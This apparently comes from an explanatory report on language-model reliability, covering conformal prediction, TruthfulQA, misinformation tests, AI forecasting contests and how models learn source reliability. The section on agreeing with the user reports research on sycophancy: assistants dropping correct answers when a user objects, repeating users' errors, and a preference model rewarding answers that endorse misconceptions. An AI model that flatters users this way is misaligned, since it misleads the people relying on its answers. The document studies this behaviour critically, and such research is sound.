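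Changes from one day to the next are also harder to interpret than disagreement among ten samples taken at the same time. An answer may change by chance, because the model was updated or because new pages appeared on the web, and sometimes the new answer is better. In a separate trial, Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims before and after publishing its own fact checks. Most models at first identified an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as a real photograph, but all of those gave the correct answer after the fact check appeared. Grok corrected its answer about an invented quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then produced the false claim that he was not mayor. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had tested the models through developer channels, which differ from the products most people use.

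Even the newest models answer easy questions inconsistently. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, repeats simple questions in arithmetic, reading and logic. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right every time on just over 92% of the groups of questions. When one right answer in several attempts was enough, the top twelve models all scored at least 99.3%. Most of the failures therefore involved a mix of right and wrong answers, which comparing the answers can expose.

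### From a score to a guarantee

A user can't tell from an entropy of 0.90 nats how often the system will be wrong. Conformal prediction, which the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, can turn almost any uncertainty score into a limit on the error rate. The system gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and an error means that the set leaves out the right answer.

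The developer starts with $n$ questions whose answers are known and gives each right answer a score that is higher the less the model favoured it. One choice is one minus the share of samples that gave that answer. In the earlier example, the scores are 0.4 for 1871, 0.7 for 1872 and 0.9 for 1869. The developer sorts the $n$ scores from lowest to highest and, for a chosen error rate $a$, takes as the threshold the score in position

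$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-a) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For each new question, the system returns every answer that scores no higher than the threshold. With 99 checked questions and $a$ at 10%, $k$ is 90. If the 90th score were 0.75, the system would return "1871 or 1872".

This works because, if the new question comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in one of the last ten, so the set misses the right answer at most 10% of the time. The argument assumes nothing about how the model works or how good the score is, but it does need enough examples. With eight, $k$ would be 9, a position that doesn't exist, and the set would have to contain every possible answer to keep the guarantee.

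A poor scoring method leaves the guarantee intact but makes the sets too large to be useful. If a model always repeats the same falsehood, the right answer never appears among its samples and gets the worst score, 1. Once ten of the 99 checked questions are like this, the threshold is also 1 and the set must include answers that the model never gave. Conformal prediction can't make repeated sampling detect these falsehoods, but it does prevent a developer from promising a 10% error rate without accounting for them.

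A system that must give one answer or none can use the same rule with semantic entropy. The developer sorts 99 wrong answers from most to least uncertain and withholds any future answer at least as uncertain as the 90th. At most 10% of future wrong answers will then get through, but wrong answers can make up more than 10% of the answers released. For example, if the system gets 30 of every 100 questions wrong and releases only 20 answers, about 3 of those 20, or 15%, are wrong.

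The promised miss rate depends on the new questions resembling the old ones. More precisely, the old and new examples must be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Suppose half of the checked questions concern sport, where the sets miss the right answer 2% of the time, and half concern law, where they miss it 18% of the time. The overall rate is 10%, as promised. If a law firm then adopts the system, the rate rises to 18%, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed. Misleading context can also raise the rate. A threshold set on Xu and colleagues' 995 questions in their original form would have classed every answer as safe, but two-thirds of the answers were wrong after the model received the misleading messages.

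If developers know how the mix of questions has changed, they can weight the checked examples to match. Changes in the facts are harder to correct for. When a government alters a benefit rate, a model that has learned the old figure may keep repeating it in all ten samples, and neither the entropy of its answers nor the threshold will change. The error rate rises, but developers have no sign of this until somebody checks new answers against the new rules.

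## False beliefs copied from people: the TruthfulQA test

Some of the errors that a model repeats in every sample are also common among people. Many people believe that cracking your knuckles leads to arthritis, and GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020, gave the same answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built the *TruthfulQA* test around such misconceptions. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if the training text makes it likely.

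GPT-3 also answered that 1241 × 123 is 14,812, when the correct answer is 152,643. Learning the training text better should fix that error, because correct multiplication predicts the text better. But it should also make imitative falsehoods more common, because in those cases the false answer predicts the text better. Imitative falsehoods arise only if people made the mistake first, whereas a model can wrongly guess a birthday that is rarely mentioned even if its training text has no errors.

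### The questions and the first scores

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracies and fiction. They first wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tested them several times on the largest GPT-3 model, and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. An answer counted as true only if it was literally true, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counted as false. "I don't know" counted as true because it asserts nothing false, and a second score recorded whether each answer was informative.

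One person with internet access answered 250 of the questions, with a suggested limit of two minutes each. This person's answers were true 94% of the time and both true and informative 87% of the time. The table gives the results for GPT-3. The last two rows show results for the largest version with prompts meant to make it more truthful or less truthful.

| GPT-3 version | True | Informative | True and informative |
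|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| 175 billion, "helpful" prompt | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| 175 billion, "harmful" prompt | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

The test became famous for showing that larger models were less truthful. From the smallest version to the largest, the share of true answers fell by almost 17 points. But the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by four points, so much of the smallest version's score had come from uninformative answers. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it replied only "You smash a mirror," while the largest version gave the false answer that you would have seven years of bad luck.

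Empty answers can't fully explain why larger models did worse, though, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version that offers no empty answers. No model did significantly better than guessing on that version.

Lin and colleagues' selection of questions also lowered the largest GPT-3's score, since they had removed many that it got right. On the 380 questions they hadn't tried on it, the average truth score fell from 0.38 for the smallest version to 0.26 for the 6.7-billion-parameter one, then rose slightly to 0.28 for the largest. But GPT-Neo/J, a family of open models not used to select the questions, showed a similar decline, from 44% true answers at 125 million parameters to 27% at 6 billion. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense, truthfulness improved with size in every family, so the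 form of the questions was not the main problem.

### A weak guide to current models

In an appendix on newer models, Lin and colleagues report that the decline with size reversed among the largest, whose scores on the multiple-choice version rose slowly with size. The newer models also differed in training. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if every conversation began with a prompt encouraging helpful, honest and harmless answers, and without that training, its scores fell with size as before. Similarly, OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before post-training, and that post-training produced most of the improvement.

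A high score is now weak evidence that a model is truthful. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, so recent training text probably includes them. Developers can also train for the test. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) raised the Alpaca model's truthfulness from 39% to 74% by training it on TruthfulQA questions other than the ones they tested it on.

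*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed a further flaw in the multiple-choice version. A simple decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no checks, could score 79.6% with the question hidden. The test's creators explained in their reply, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, that many of the wrong options paraphrase one another, so a test-taker who sees all the options can often pick the odd one out. The original method avoided this by having the model rate each option separately, but many later users showed the options together.

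The creators then released a version with two options per question. *Judging by the cover*, an audit of that version, could still distinguish true answers from false ones without using the questions, based on six surface features such as word count and the number of negations. TurnTrout also advises against using HaluEval, one of the six question sets in Michael and colleagues' study of stated confidence.

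An outside checker disagreed with the answer key on 7 of 100 questions, although Lin and colleagues suspect that the checker was wrong on some of them. Small differences between scores above 90% may therefore mean nothing.

### Who seems to be speaking

A model trained to predict text has to predict what a particular writer would put next, and writers disagree. If $k$ stands for a kind of writer, the probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ is

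$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_k P(k \mid q)\, P(a \mid k, q).$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of superstitious writers and 5% of factual writers would say a broken mirror brings bad luck. If a question's wording makes it 70% likely that the writer is superstitious, the probability of "bad luck" is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.05$, or about 65%. If the question is written in the style of a physics textbook and the chance of a superstitious writer drops to 10%, the probability of "bad luck" falls to about 14%, even though the model has the same information about mirrors.

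Text that already contains a falsehood shifts these odds further. By Bayes' rule, a model that gave the two kinds of writer equal odds should be 95% sure that the writer is superstitious after reading "bad luck" once.

Joshi and colleagues propose that models learn to separate truth from falsehood by grouping sources that tend to be truthful, such as the BBC and the *New York Times*, into what the paper calls a truthful persona. No single source is right about everything, but these sources may share a style and agree on many facts, which would let a model group them. The model could then infer from the context whether that persona is speaking and continue the text accordingly.

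Their first experiment tested whether a simple classifier could predict if Alpaca's answer would be true, using only the model's internal numbers from the question, before it answered. The classifier reached up to about 70% accuracy, a modest result because always guessing "false" would have been right about 60% of the time. It also beat chance within five of the six largest question categories, so it wasn't relying on topic alone.

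The training result is stronger evidence. The training and test questions were factually unrelated, so learning about blood types and personality, for example, couldn't teach Alpaca anything about climate. Training on false answers had the opposite effect and reduced truthfulness to 10%. The same amount of training on ordinary trivia didn't help.

But the model may have learned patterns in the test's questions and answers as well as a truthful persona. Joshi and colleagues note that many of the questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on truthful answers raised the score from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on untruthful answers lowered it to 31%.

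To find out what the training text must contain, they also trained small models from scratch on equations by invented authors. Each of four operators had a true and a false meaning. If these were addition and subtraction, 3 op 2 would be 5 for some authors and 1 for others. In one version of the data, two authors almost always used the true meanings and a third almost never did. The model also saw four more authors use three of the operators. On the fourth operator, it predicted true results for the author who had been truthful on the other three and false results for the one who had been untruthful.

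In another version, the first three authors were each truthful about a different pair of operators, with little overlap. All the true answers were still in the data, but the pattern disappeared, and the model tended to predict false results even for the most truthful of the other authors.

Classifiers could read both the true and the false answer from the model's internal numbers, whichever author it was imitating. This suggests that the model computed both answers and then selected one. However, every equation began with a label identifying its author, whereas a model processing web text has to infer the author.

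Post-training teaches a model to write in another role, that of the assistant. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced what small models write about their own consciousness through each stage of training. Stock denials of consciousness were almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example conversations used later. Without the formatting that marks an assistant's turn, the trained models largely went back to writing as they had before post-training. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and larger ones may stay in the assistant role more consistently.

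### Do true statements fit together?

A more optimistic argument doesn't depend on recognising good sources. True statements constrain one another because they describe one world, while mistakes can go in any direction. For example, 200 coordinates determine all 4,950 straight-line distances between 100 towns on a map. A model that stores the coordinates can predict every correct distance, including those nobody has printed. If writers make separate mistakes, each mistake must be stored separately. Training a model with limited capacity should therefore favour representing the true map and treating the mistakes as noise.

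The argument works even if most writers are wrong. Suppose 40% of the texts that mention a battle give the right year and the other 60% are spread evenly over twelve wrong years. Each wrong year then appears in 5% of the texts, so the right year is easily the most common. In principle, a model could be more accurate than its typical source. The next section covers forecasting contests, which can test whether any models are.

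If the same 60% give the same wrong year, the most common answer is false. This happens with misconceptions because people copy them from one another instead of making the mistake independently. Some misconceptions also have a consistent structure. Astrologers agree on the dates of each sign and the character that goes with it, so a model can compress their writing much as it compresses the map. A model can use coherence to tell which statements belong together, but not which set of them describes the world. A false belief is easier to detect if it conflicts with many other things in print, as a flat Earth conflicts with airline timetables, than if it conflicts with very little, like a harmless belief about knuckles.

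A model can also benefit from representing the truth without benefiting from stating it. To predict a superstitious writer's text well, it has to represent what that writer would say, and the equation experiment suggests that a model can hold the true answer and the false one at once. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether true answers are simpler to model than false ones in real text.

TruthfulQA can't settle how far coherence helps, because it covers only misconceptions that somebody has already corrected in print. Every question has a source that supports the accepted answer, often a Wikipedia page. No benchmark of this kind can include an error that nearly everyone still shares, including the people who write tests.

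### Learning to agree with the user

People also influence a model when they grade its answers. In preference training, graders choose the better of two answers, a second program called a preference model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the assistant to give answers that the preference model scores highly. Graders may prefer answers that agree with them, so the assistant may learn to agree with people even when they are wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

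When a user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy dropped by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2 and the smallest in GPT-4. In another test, the user responded to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error in their analysis, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

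To test whether graders reward agreement with the user's views, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, then used those features to predict which answer people had preferred. Agreement was consistently among the best predictors, but no feature changed the chance of an answer being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Graders also rewarded truthfulness.

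In a test on 266 misconceptions, the preference model used to train Claude 2 scored an answer that endorsed the user's misconception higher than a plain correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the sycophantic answer, because it was the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts and the correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the preference model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

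Some sycophancy was already present before Claude 2's reinforcement learning began, so preference training can't be the only cause. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured it in 13 versions of open models, from pretraining to release. Pretrained models largely lacked the tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every post-trained model had it. When the objection named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones. A model's high confidence in an answer therefore doesn't mean it will keep that answer when a user objects.

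Giving way is sometimes right, because an objection can be evidence. Suppose a model is 70% sure of an answer, and users object to 60% of wrong answers but only 10% of right ones. After an objection, the probability that the answer is right should fall to

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.6} = 0.28.$$

In the experiment with Claude 1.3, the objection followed every answer, right or wrong, so it carried no information, but the model had no way to detect that. A good test of sycophancy would compare how much an answer changes with how much the objection justifies changing it. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found that researchers measure sycophancy in five ways. They also object that none of these researchers studied whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

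### Falsehoods still in circulation

TruthfulQA's misconceptions are mostly old, and corrections are easy to find. A false claim about this week's news may spread to many websites before anyone corrects it, and a chatbot that searches the web will find the false versions first. NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, tests ten leading chatbots on such claims. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the share of answers containing false information rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, while refusals fell from 31% to zero as chatbots gained web search. The drop in refusals explains only part of the increase, because the share of false answers among questions the chatbots did answer also rose, from about 26% to 35%.

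More recent results are better. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true. In July 2026, six chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR counted muddled answers as failures, including one from Meta AI whose first note of caution came in the sixth paragraph. The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries above search results did so more often.

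State-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. These sources may have misled Claude, or there may have been few reliable pages on those stories. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are few. The developer's country may also affect how often a chatbot fails. NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing* reports that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims related to China 53% of the time.

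Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually improves its answer. Unlike "I don't think that's right", this request gives no hint of what the user wants to hear.

Full Fact's before-and-after trial, described in the previous section and published in August 2026, had less favourable results. Over five months, staff recorded 39 major errors by ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models, 33 of them before the fact checks appeared and six after. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so there is no error rate to compare with NPR's.

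Of the 33 earlier errors, 27 concerned pictures or videos. For example, Grok and ChatGPT said footage of a fire in Glasgow was from Tel Aviv. Failing to identify a picture is a different problem from repeating a popular belief. One of the other errors is closer to what TruthfulQA tests. A Gemini model correctly said there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London, but then said the King had intervened in the city's affairs and cited fake news articles as evidence.

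Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Full Fact's corrections were online by then, and published corrections can make a large difference. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which models judged claims with and without summaries of relevant articles from the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The best combination scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, up from 0.27 without the summaries. A summary of a fact check usually includes the verdict, so these models mainly had to read and apply it. In the first round of Full Fact's trial, the chatbots had to answer before Full Fact's verdict was available.

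## Forecasting contests: confidence tested on events no text records

Forecasting questions are a cleaner test of a model's confidence than a published benchmark such as TruthfulQA. The model estimates how likely a future event is, and its forecast is scored once the outcome is known. It can't have memorised the result of an election that hasn't happened yet, or learned it from a fact-checker or a published answer key.

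One outcome proves little, since a 70% forecast of rain may have been good even if the day stays dry. A fair test needs many questions and a proper scoring rule, and it has to wait for the events. To save time, researchers often run backtests, in which a model forecasts past events using only pages written before them. Alur, Stadie and colleagues warn in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) that later information leaks in easily. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), Murphy used date filters, a model that screened the search results and two other safeguards, but a check still found later information in 1.5% of the results that got through. Contests about future events avoid this problem.

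### The Metaculus contests of 2026

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs two contests that compare people with AI systems, or bots. One, the Metaculus Cup, is open to anyone and has new topical questions each week. It offers $5,000 in prizes, which bots can't win. In the spring 2026 Cup, people came first and second and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August, with the summer Cup still under way, a bot was first, people were second and third, and bots held five of the top ten places.

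Each Cup has only about fifty questions and many entrants, so luck helps decide who wins. De Neufville works with Preseen and thinks AI forecasters are now close to the best human forecasters, but still compares such results to exhibition matches.

FutureEval, the other contest, is more controlled. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their records on the site, with a team of ten bots. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring season, in which both teams answered the same 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots had the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions, and usually took the median of their forecasts as the team's answer.

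If the bots gave the actual outcome a probability $b$ and the professionals gave it $h$, the bots' score on a yes-or-no question is

$$100 \ln \frac{b}{h}.$$

One spring question was whether OpenAI would file to list its shares before 15 March. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bots said 10% and the professionals 5%. If OpenAI didn't file, the bots would score $100\ln(0.90/0.95)$, or about −5. If it did, they would score $100\ln(0.10/0.05)$, or about +69. The bots would lose 1.7 points on average if the true chance were 5%, and gain 2.1 if it were 10%. They can't change the professionals' forecast, $h$, so they do best to state the probability they believe.

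| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the professionals gave it, for example 66% instead of 80%. The summer gap of −0.26 is negligible, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for it, which implies a margin of error of about six points (the source of the last interval in the table). The result is a statistical tie, and either team could be several points better.

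The averages also don't show where the points came from. In spring, the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. One surprise can outweigh a dozen small losses, as the OpenAI example shows. The bots were ahead on questions with a numerical answer and behind on the rest, though Wilson cautions that these samples are small.

Individual professionals still do better than individual bots. In summer, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Wilson found that a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, far below the team of ten bots.

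### How a forecasting bot works

Metaculus enters its own simple bots as a baseline. Each one searches the news, gives the results to a language model with a prompt of about thirty lines, collects five forecasts and combines them. Before stating a probability, the model must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way each answer could come about. The prompt also recommends giving extra weight to the status quo. This is sensible in these contests, since 67% of the yes-or-no questions in spring resolved to "no".

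The best of these simple bots placed 18th of 173 in spring, so the leading entrants now benefit from more elaborate designs. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that this benefit equals about nine months of progress in the underlying models, and that only bots already using a strong model get it. Winning bots used an average of 1.7 research sources, compared with 1.0 for the others.

The AIA Forecaster, from a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater, has several copies of a model research the question separately, each choosing its next search based on what it has already found. One copy might look up how often central banks have cut rates in similar conditions (a base rate), while another finds a recent speech. A supervising model then reads all the reasoning, looks for disagreements, runs further searches to settle them, and produces a single forecast. In Murphy's system, each copy instead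 keeps a probability and a list of the evidence for and against, and revises both after every search.

Combining forecasts helps because single runs are unstable. A run may miss an important article or fix on the wrong base rate. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the errors peculiar to each run and $\tau^2$ the variance of the error that all runs share, the average of $K$ forecasts has an expected squared error of

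$$\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}.$$

With $\sigma$ at 10 percentage points and $\tau$ at 5, averaging five runs reduces the typical error from about 11 points to about 7. No number of runs can bring it below 5, because averaging, like semantic entropy, does nothing about an error that every run repeats.

It is less clear that anything beats a plain average of the forecasts. When Alur and colleagues had a model read all the forecasts and choose a final figure, it gave outliers too much weight and did worse than the average. Their supervisor, which searches for missing facts, did better. But Murphy found that a similar supervisor did worse than the average on other questions.

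The last step is a statistical adjustment. Alur and colleagues found that models hedge, giving perhaps 60% to an event whose true probability is 85%. They correct this with Platt scaling, which in its simplest form raises the odds to a fixed power:

$$\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{a}.$$

With $a = \sqrt{3}$, a forecast of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes about 92%, while 50% does not change. Alur and colleagues report large gains from such corrections, but Murphy later found no clear overall benefit with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), the same adjustment with the same power made the Brier score slightly worse, from 0.152 to 0.154. Newer models may hedge less, in which case a correction designed for older ones would make them overconfident.

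### Calibration and discrimination in forecasts

A contest score combines calibration with discrimination. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) separates them with a formula from 1973. Put the forecasts into groups that share a stated probability $p_k$, with $n_k$ forecasts in each. If the event happened in a share $o_k$ of group $k$ and a share $o$ of all $N$ cases, then

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - o_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k - o)^2 \;+\; o(1-o).$$

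The first term is the calibration error. The second, called resolution, reflects discrimination. The third depends only on the events. Model B's score in the first section is 0 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.15. On the spring yes-or-no questions, someone who knew nothing about any of them and said 33% every time would have scored 0.22, so only a score well below that is impressive.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports separate figures for a related prediction task, in which half the outcomes were positive. Without extra training, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3 all had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of 50%. They separated the outcomes better than chance, but poor calibration cancelled that advantage. Training with proper scoring rules improved both their calibration and their ability to separate the outcomes. The version with the best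 Brier score reached 0.177, with an AUROC of 0.820, though other versions were better calibrated.

Platt scaling made the untrained models almost as well calibrated as the trained ones but left their discrimination unchanged. The trained models' calibration carried over to new scientific fields but their discrimination did not, the reverse of what Kadavath and colleagues found for P(IK). A forecaster can learn how cautious to be in general, but needs knowledge of the particular subject to tell likely events from unlikely ones. This may be why search matters so much to forecasting bots.

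### ForecastBench and the crowd's price

ForecastBench, a continuously updated test from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions come from prediction platforms, including markets where people bet on events. A program generates the others from data series such as share prices and conflict records. In early results quoted in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, the public 0.121 and leading models 0.122 to 0.136.

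By July 2026, several AI systems had caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranks a system from Cassi AI above the superforecasters on market questions, a first for an AI. Overall, the difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The same was true of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

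But the superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation across different questions. The institute acknowledges that this extrapolation grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but FutureEval supports its point about working conditions. FutureEval's professionals, who could confer, were still level with the bots in summer 2026, which is better evidence of parity than a comparison with forecasts from two years earlier.

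Good Judgment also examines how much of the bots' accuracy comes from market prices. On market questions, systems may see the current price, which already summarises many people's judgement. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. To test what the price contributes, Murphy built a baseline with no language model. It repeated the market price on market questions and used a historical base rate on the others. The table gives each system's Brier Index, $100(1-\sqrt{\text{BS}})$, which is 50 for someone who always forecasts 50% and 100 for a perfect forecaster.

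| System | Market questions | Data-series questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and base rate, no model | 81.5 | 58.3 | 69.9 |
| Cassi | 82.0 | 59.6 | 70.8 |
| Murphy's system | 83.8 | 62.7 | 73.3 |

Murphy's system was the only one that clearly beat the baseline overall, and its advantage came from data-series questions. On market questions, its lead was within the margin of error. These systems date from April 2026 or earlier, and later ones may do better. However, a high score on market questions can come almost entirely from human forecasts.

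Alur and colleagues tested their system on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. Its forecasts were less accurate than the market price, but combining them with the price gave better results than the price alone, so the system added information and did not merely copy the price.

### Beyond the training text

Good forecasts are evidence that a model trained on human text can be more accurate than most of the people who wrote it. This could happen because a model can average out mistakes that writers make independently, as the previous section explained. The contests don't test that explanation on its own, because the bots also search, which may account for much of their success. De Neufville thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's and that its great advantage is speed, since a model can do a week of a forecaster's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's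 bot read election results in Amharic from PDF files. Reading more files helps if they are correct, but it won't correct a mistake they all share.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting bots. If so, most of the improvement since 2025 probably comes from better models, not from the software around them.

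FutureEval's questions resolve within months and have clear answers, but many questions that matter more don't. A government may want to know how a policy would change the crime rate, but it can observe only what happens under the policy it adopts. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Its researchers are studying cause and effect with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

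Unlike TruthfulQA, forecasting can expose errors that nearly everyone shares. Underestimating AI progress may be one such error. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI solved one within months. A 5% event sometimes happens, but Alexander argues that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Scores that compare bots with people can't reveal a shared error, because if both forecast 5%, the score is $100\ln(0.05/0.05) = 0$, a tie. Only an absolute measure such as the Brier score reveals it, by giving each a penalty of 0.90.

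## Learning from training text which sources are reliable

Most claims in a model's training text are never checked against outcomes, but the text holds indirect evidence about which sources tend to be right. A fact from a Wikipedia article usually fits what other documents report, so learning it helps a model predict those documents. A fact from an anonymous post on the message board 4chan helps less often. A person who noticed this would give more weight to the next Wikipedia article than to the next 4chan post. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested whether a language model learns to do the same from ordinary training.

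They call the effect implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because the training procedure isn't designed to produce it.

### Two random tags

The researchers took 4,000 famous people from a database and wrote six questions about each, on gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. They replaced every name with a random alias, so a question about what Cleopatra did became a question about what "xyz" did, with the answer "queen". Other training examples, called definitions, linked an alias to a name. Each definition began with a tag that represented a source, such as "qwerty" in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra".

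In the first stage, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions and questions as separate examples. Definitions with one tag always matched the answers to the questions, while those with the other tag never did. For example, a definition with the second tag might link "abc" to Socrates, while the answers described a king who lived in the United Kingdom and died in the 19th century.

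In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases for new people. No questions about these people appeared in training, so the tag was the only clue to whether a definition was right. The researchers then tested the model on all six questions about each new alias.

| Stage | Tag on the definition | Questions in training? | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable (always matches the answers) | Yes | 1,000 |
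| 1 | Unreliable (never matches) | Yes | 1,000 |
| 1 | No definition | Yes | 400 |
| 2 | Reliable | No | 320 |
| 2 | Unreliable | No | 320 |
| 2 | A new tag | No | 320 |

The remaining 640 people served as further baselines.

After the second stage, the model correctly answered more questions about aliases defined with the reliable tag than about those defined with the unreliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the difference "small but significant". It was larger when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias. During training, the model had learned to reproduce both kinds of definition equally well, so better memorisation of the reliable ones can't explain the result. The model made more use of the reliable definitions when answering questions.

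The tags were random six-character strings, so the model could not rely on reputations it had learned in pretraining, as it could have with "Wikipedia" and "4chan". The researchers also repeated the experiment 20 times with new tags, new aliases and a new division of the people, so a string that happened to resemble something meaningful could not have produced the average result. Any difference in how the model treated the tags must have come from the first stage.

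### Where the effect weakens or fails

The researchers also varied how reliable the tags were. When each tag was right half the time, the model didn't distinguish between them, and the difference grew as the tags became more informative. At 95%, the tag outweighed the evidence about individual aliases. When asked for a name, the model was more likely to repeat a wrong definition that had the reliable tag than a correct one that had the unreliable tag, even though it had trained on answers that contradicted the wrong definition and supported the correct one. A careful reader would do the opposite, because a source's general record matters less once there is direct evidence about the claim.

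When the researchers asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with the brand-new tag than on those with the reliable tag. They don't know why. Someone who knows one honest source and one dishonest source would probably trust a stranger less than the first and more than the second. The result suggests that the gap between the two familiar tags may come more from learned distrust of one than from learned trust in the other. The anomaly went away when the researchers trained on the data from both stages together.

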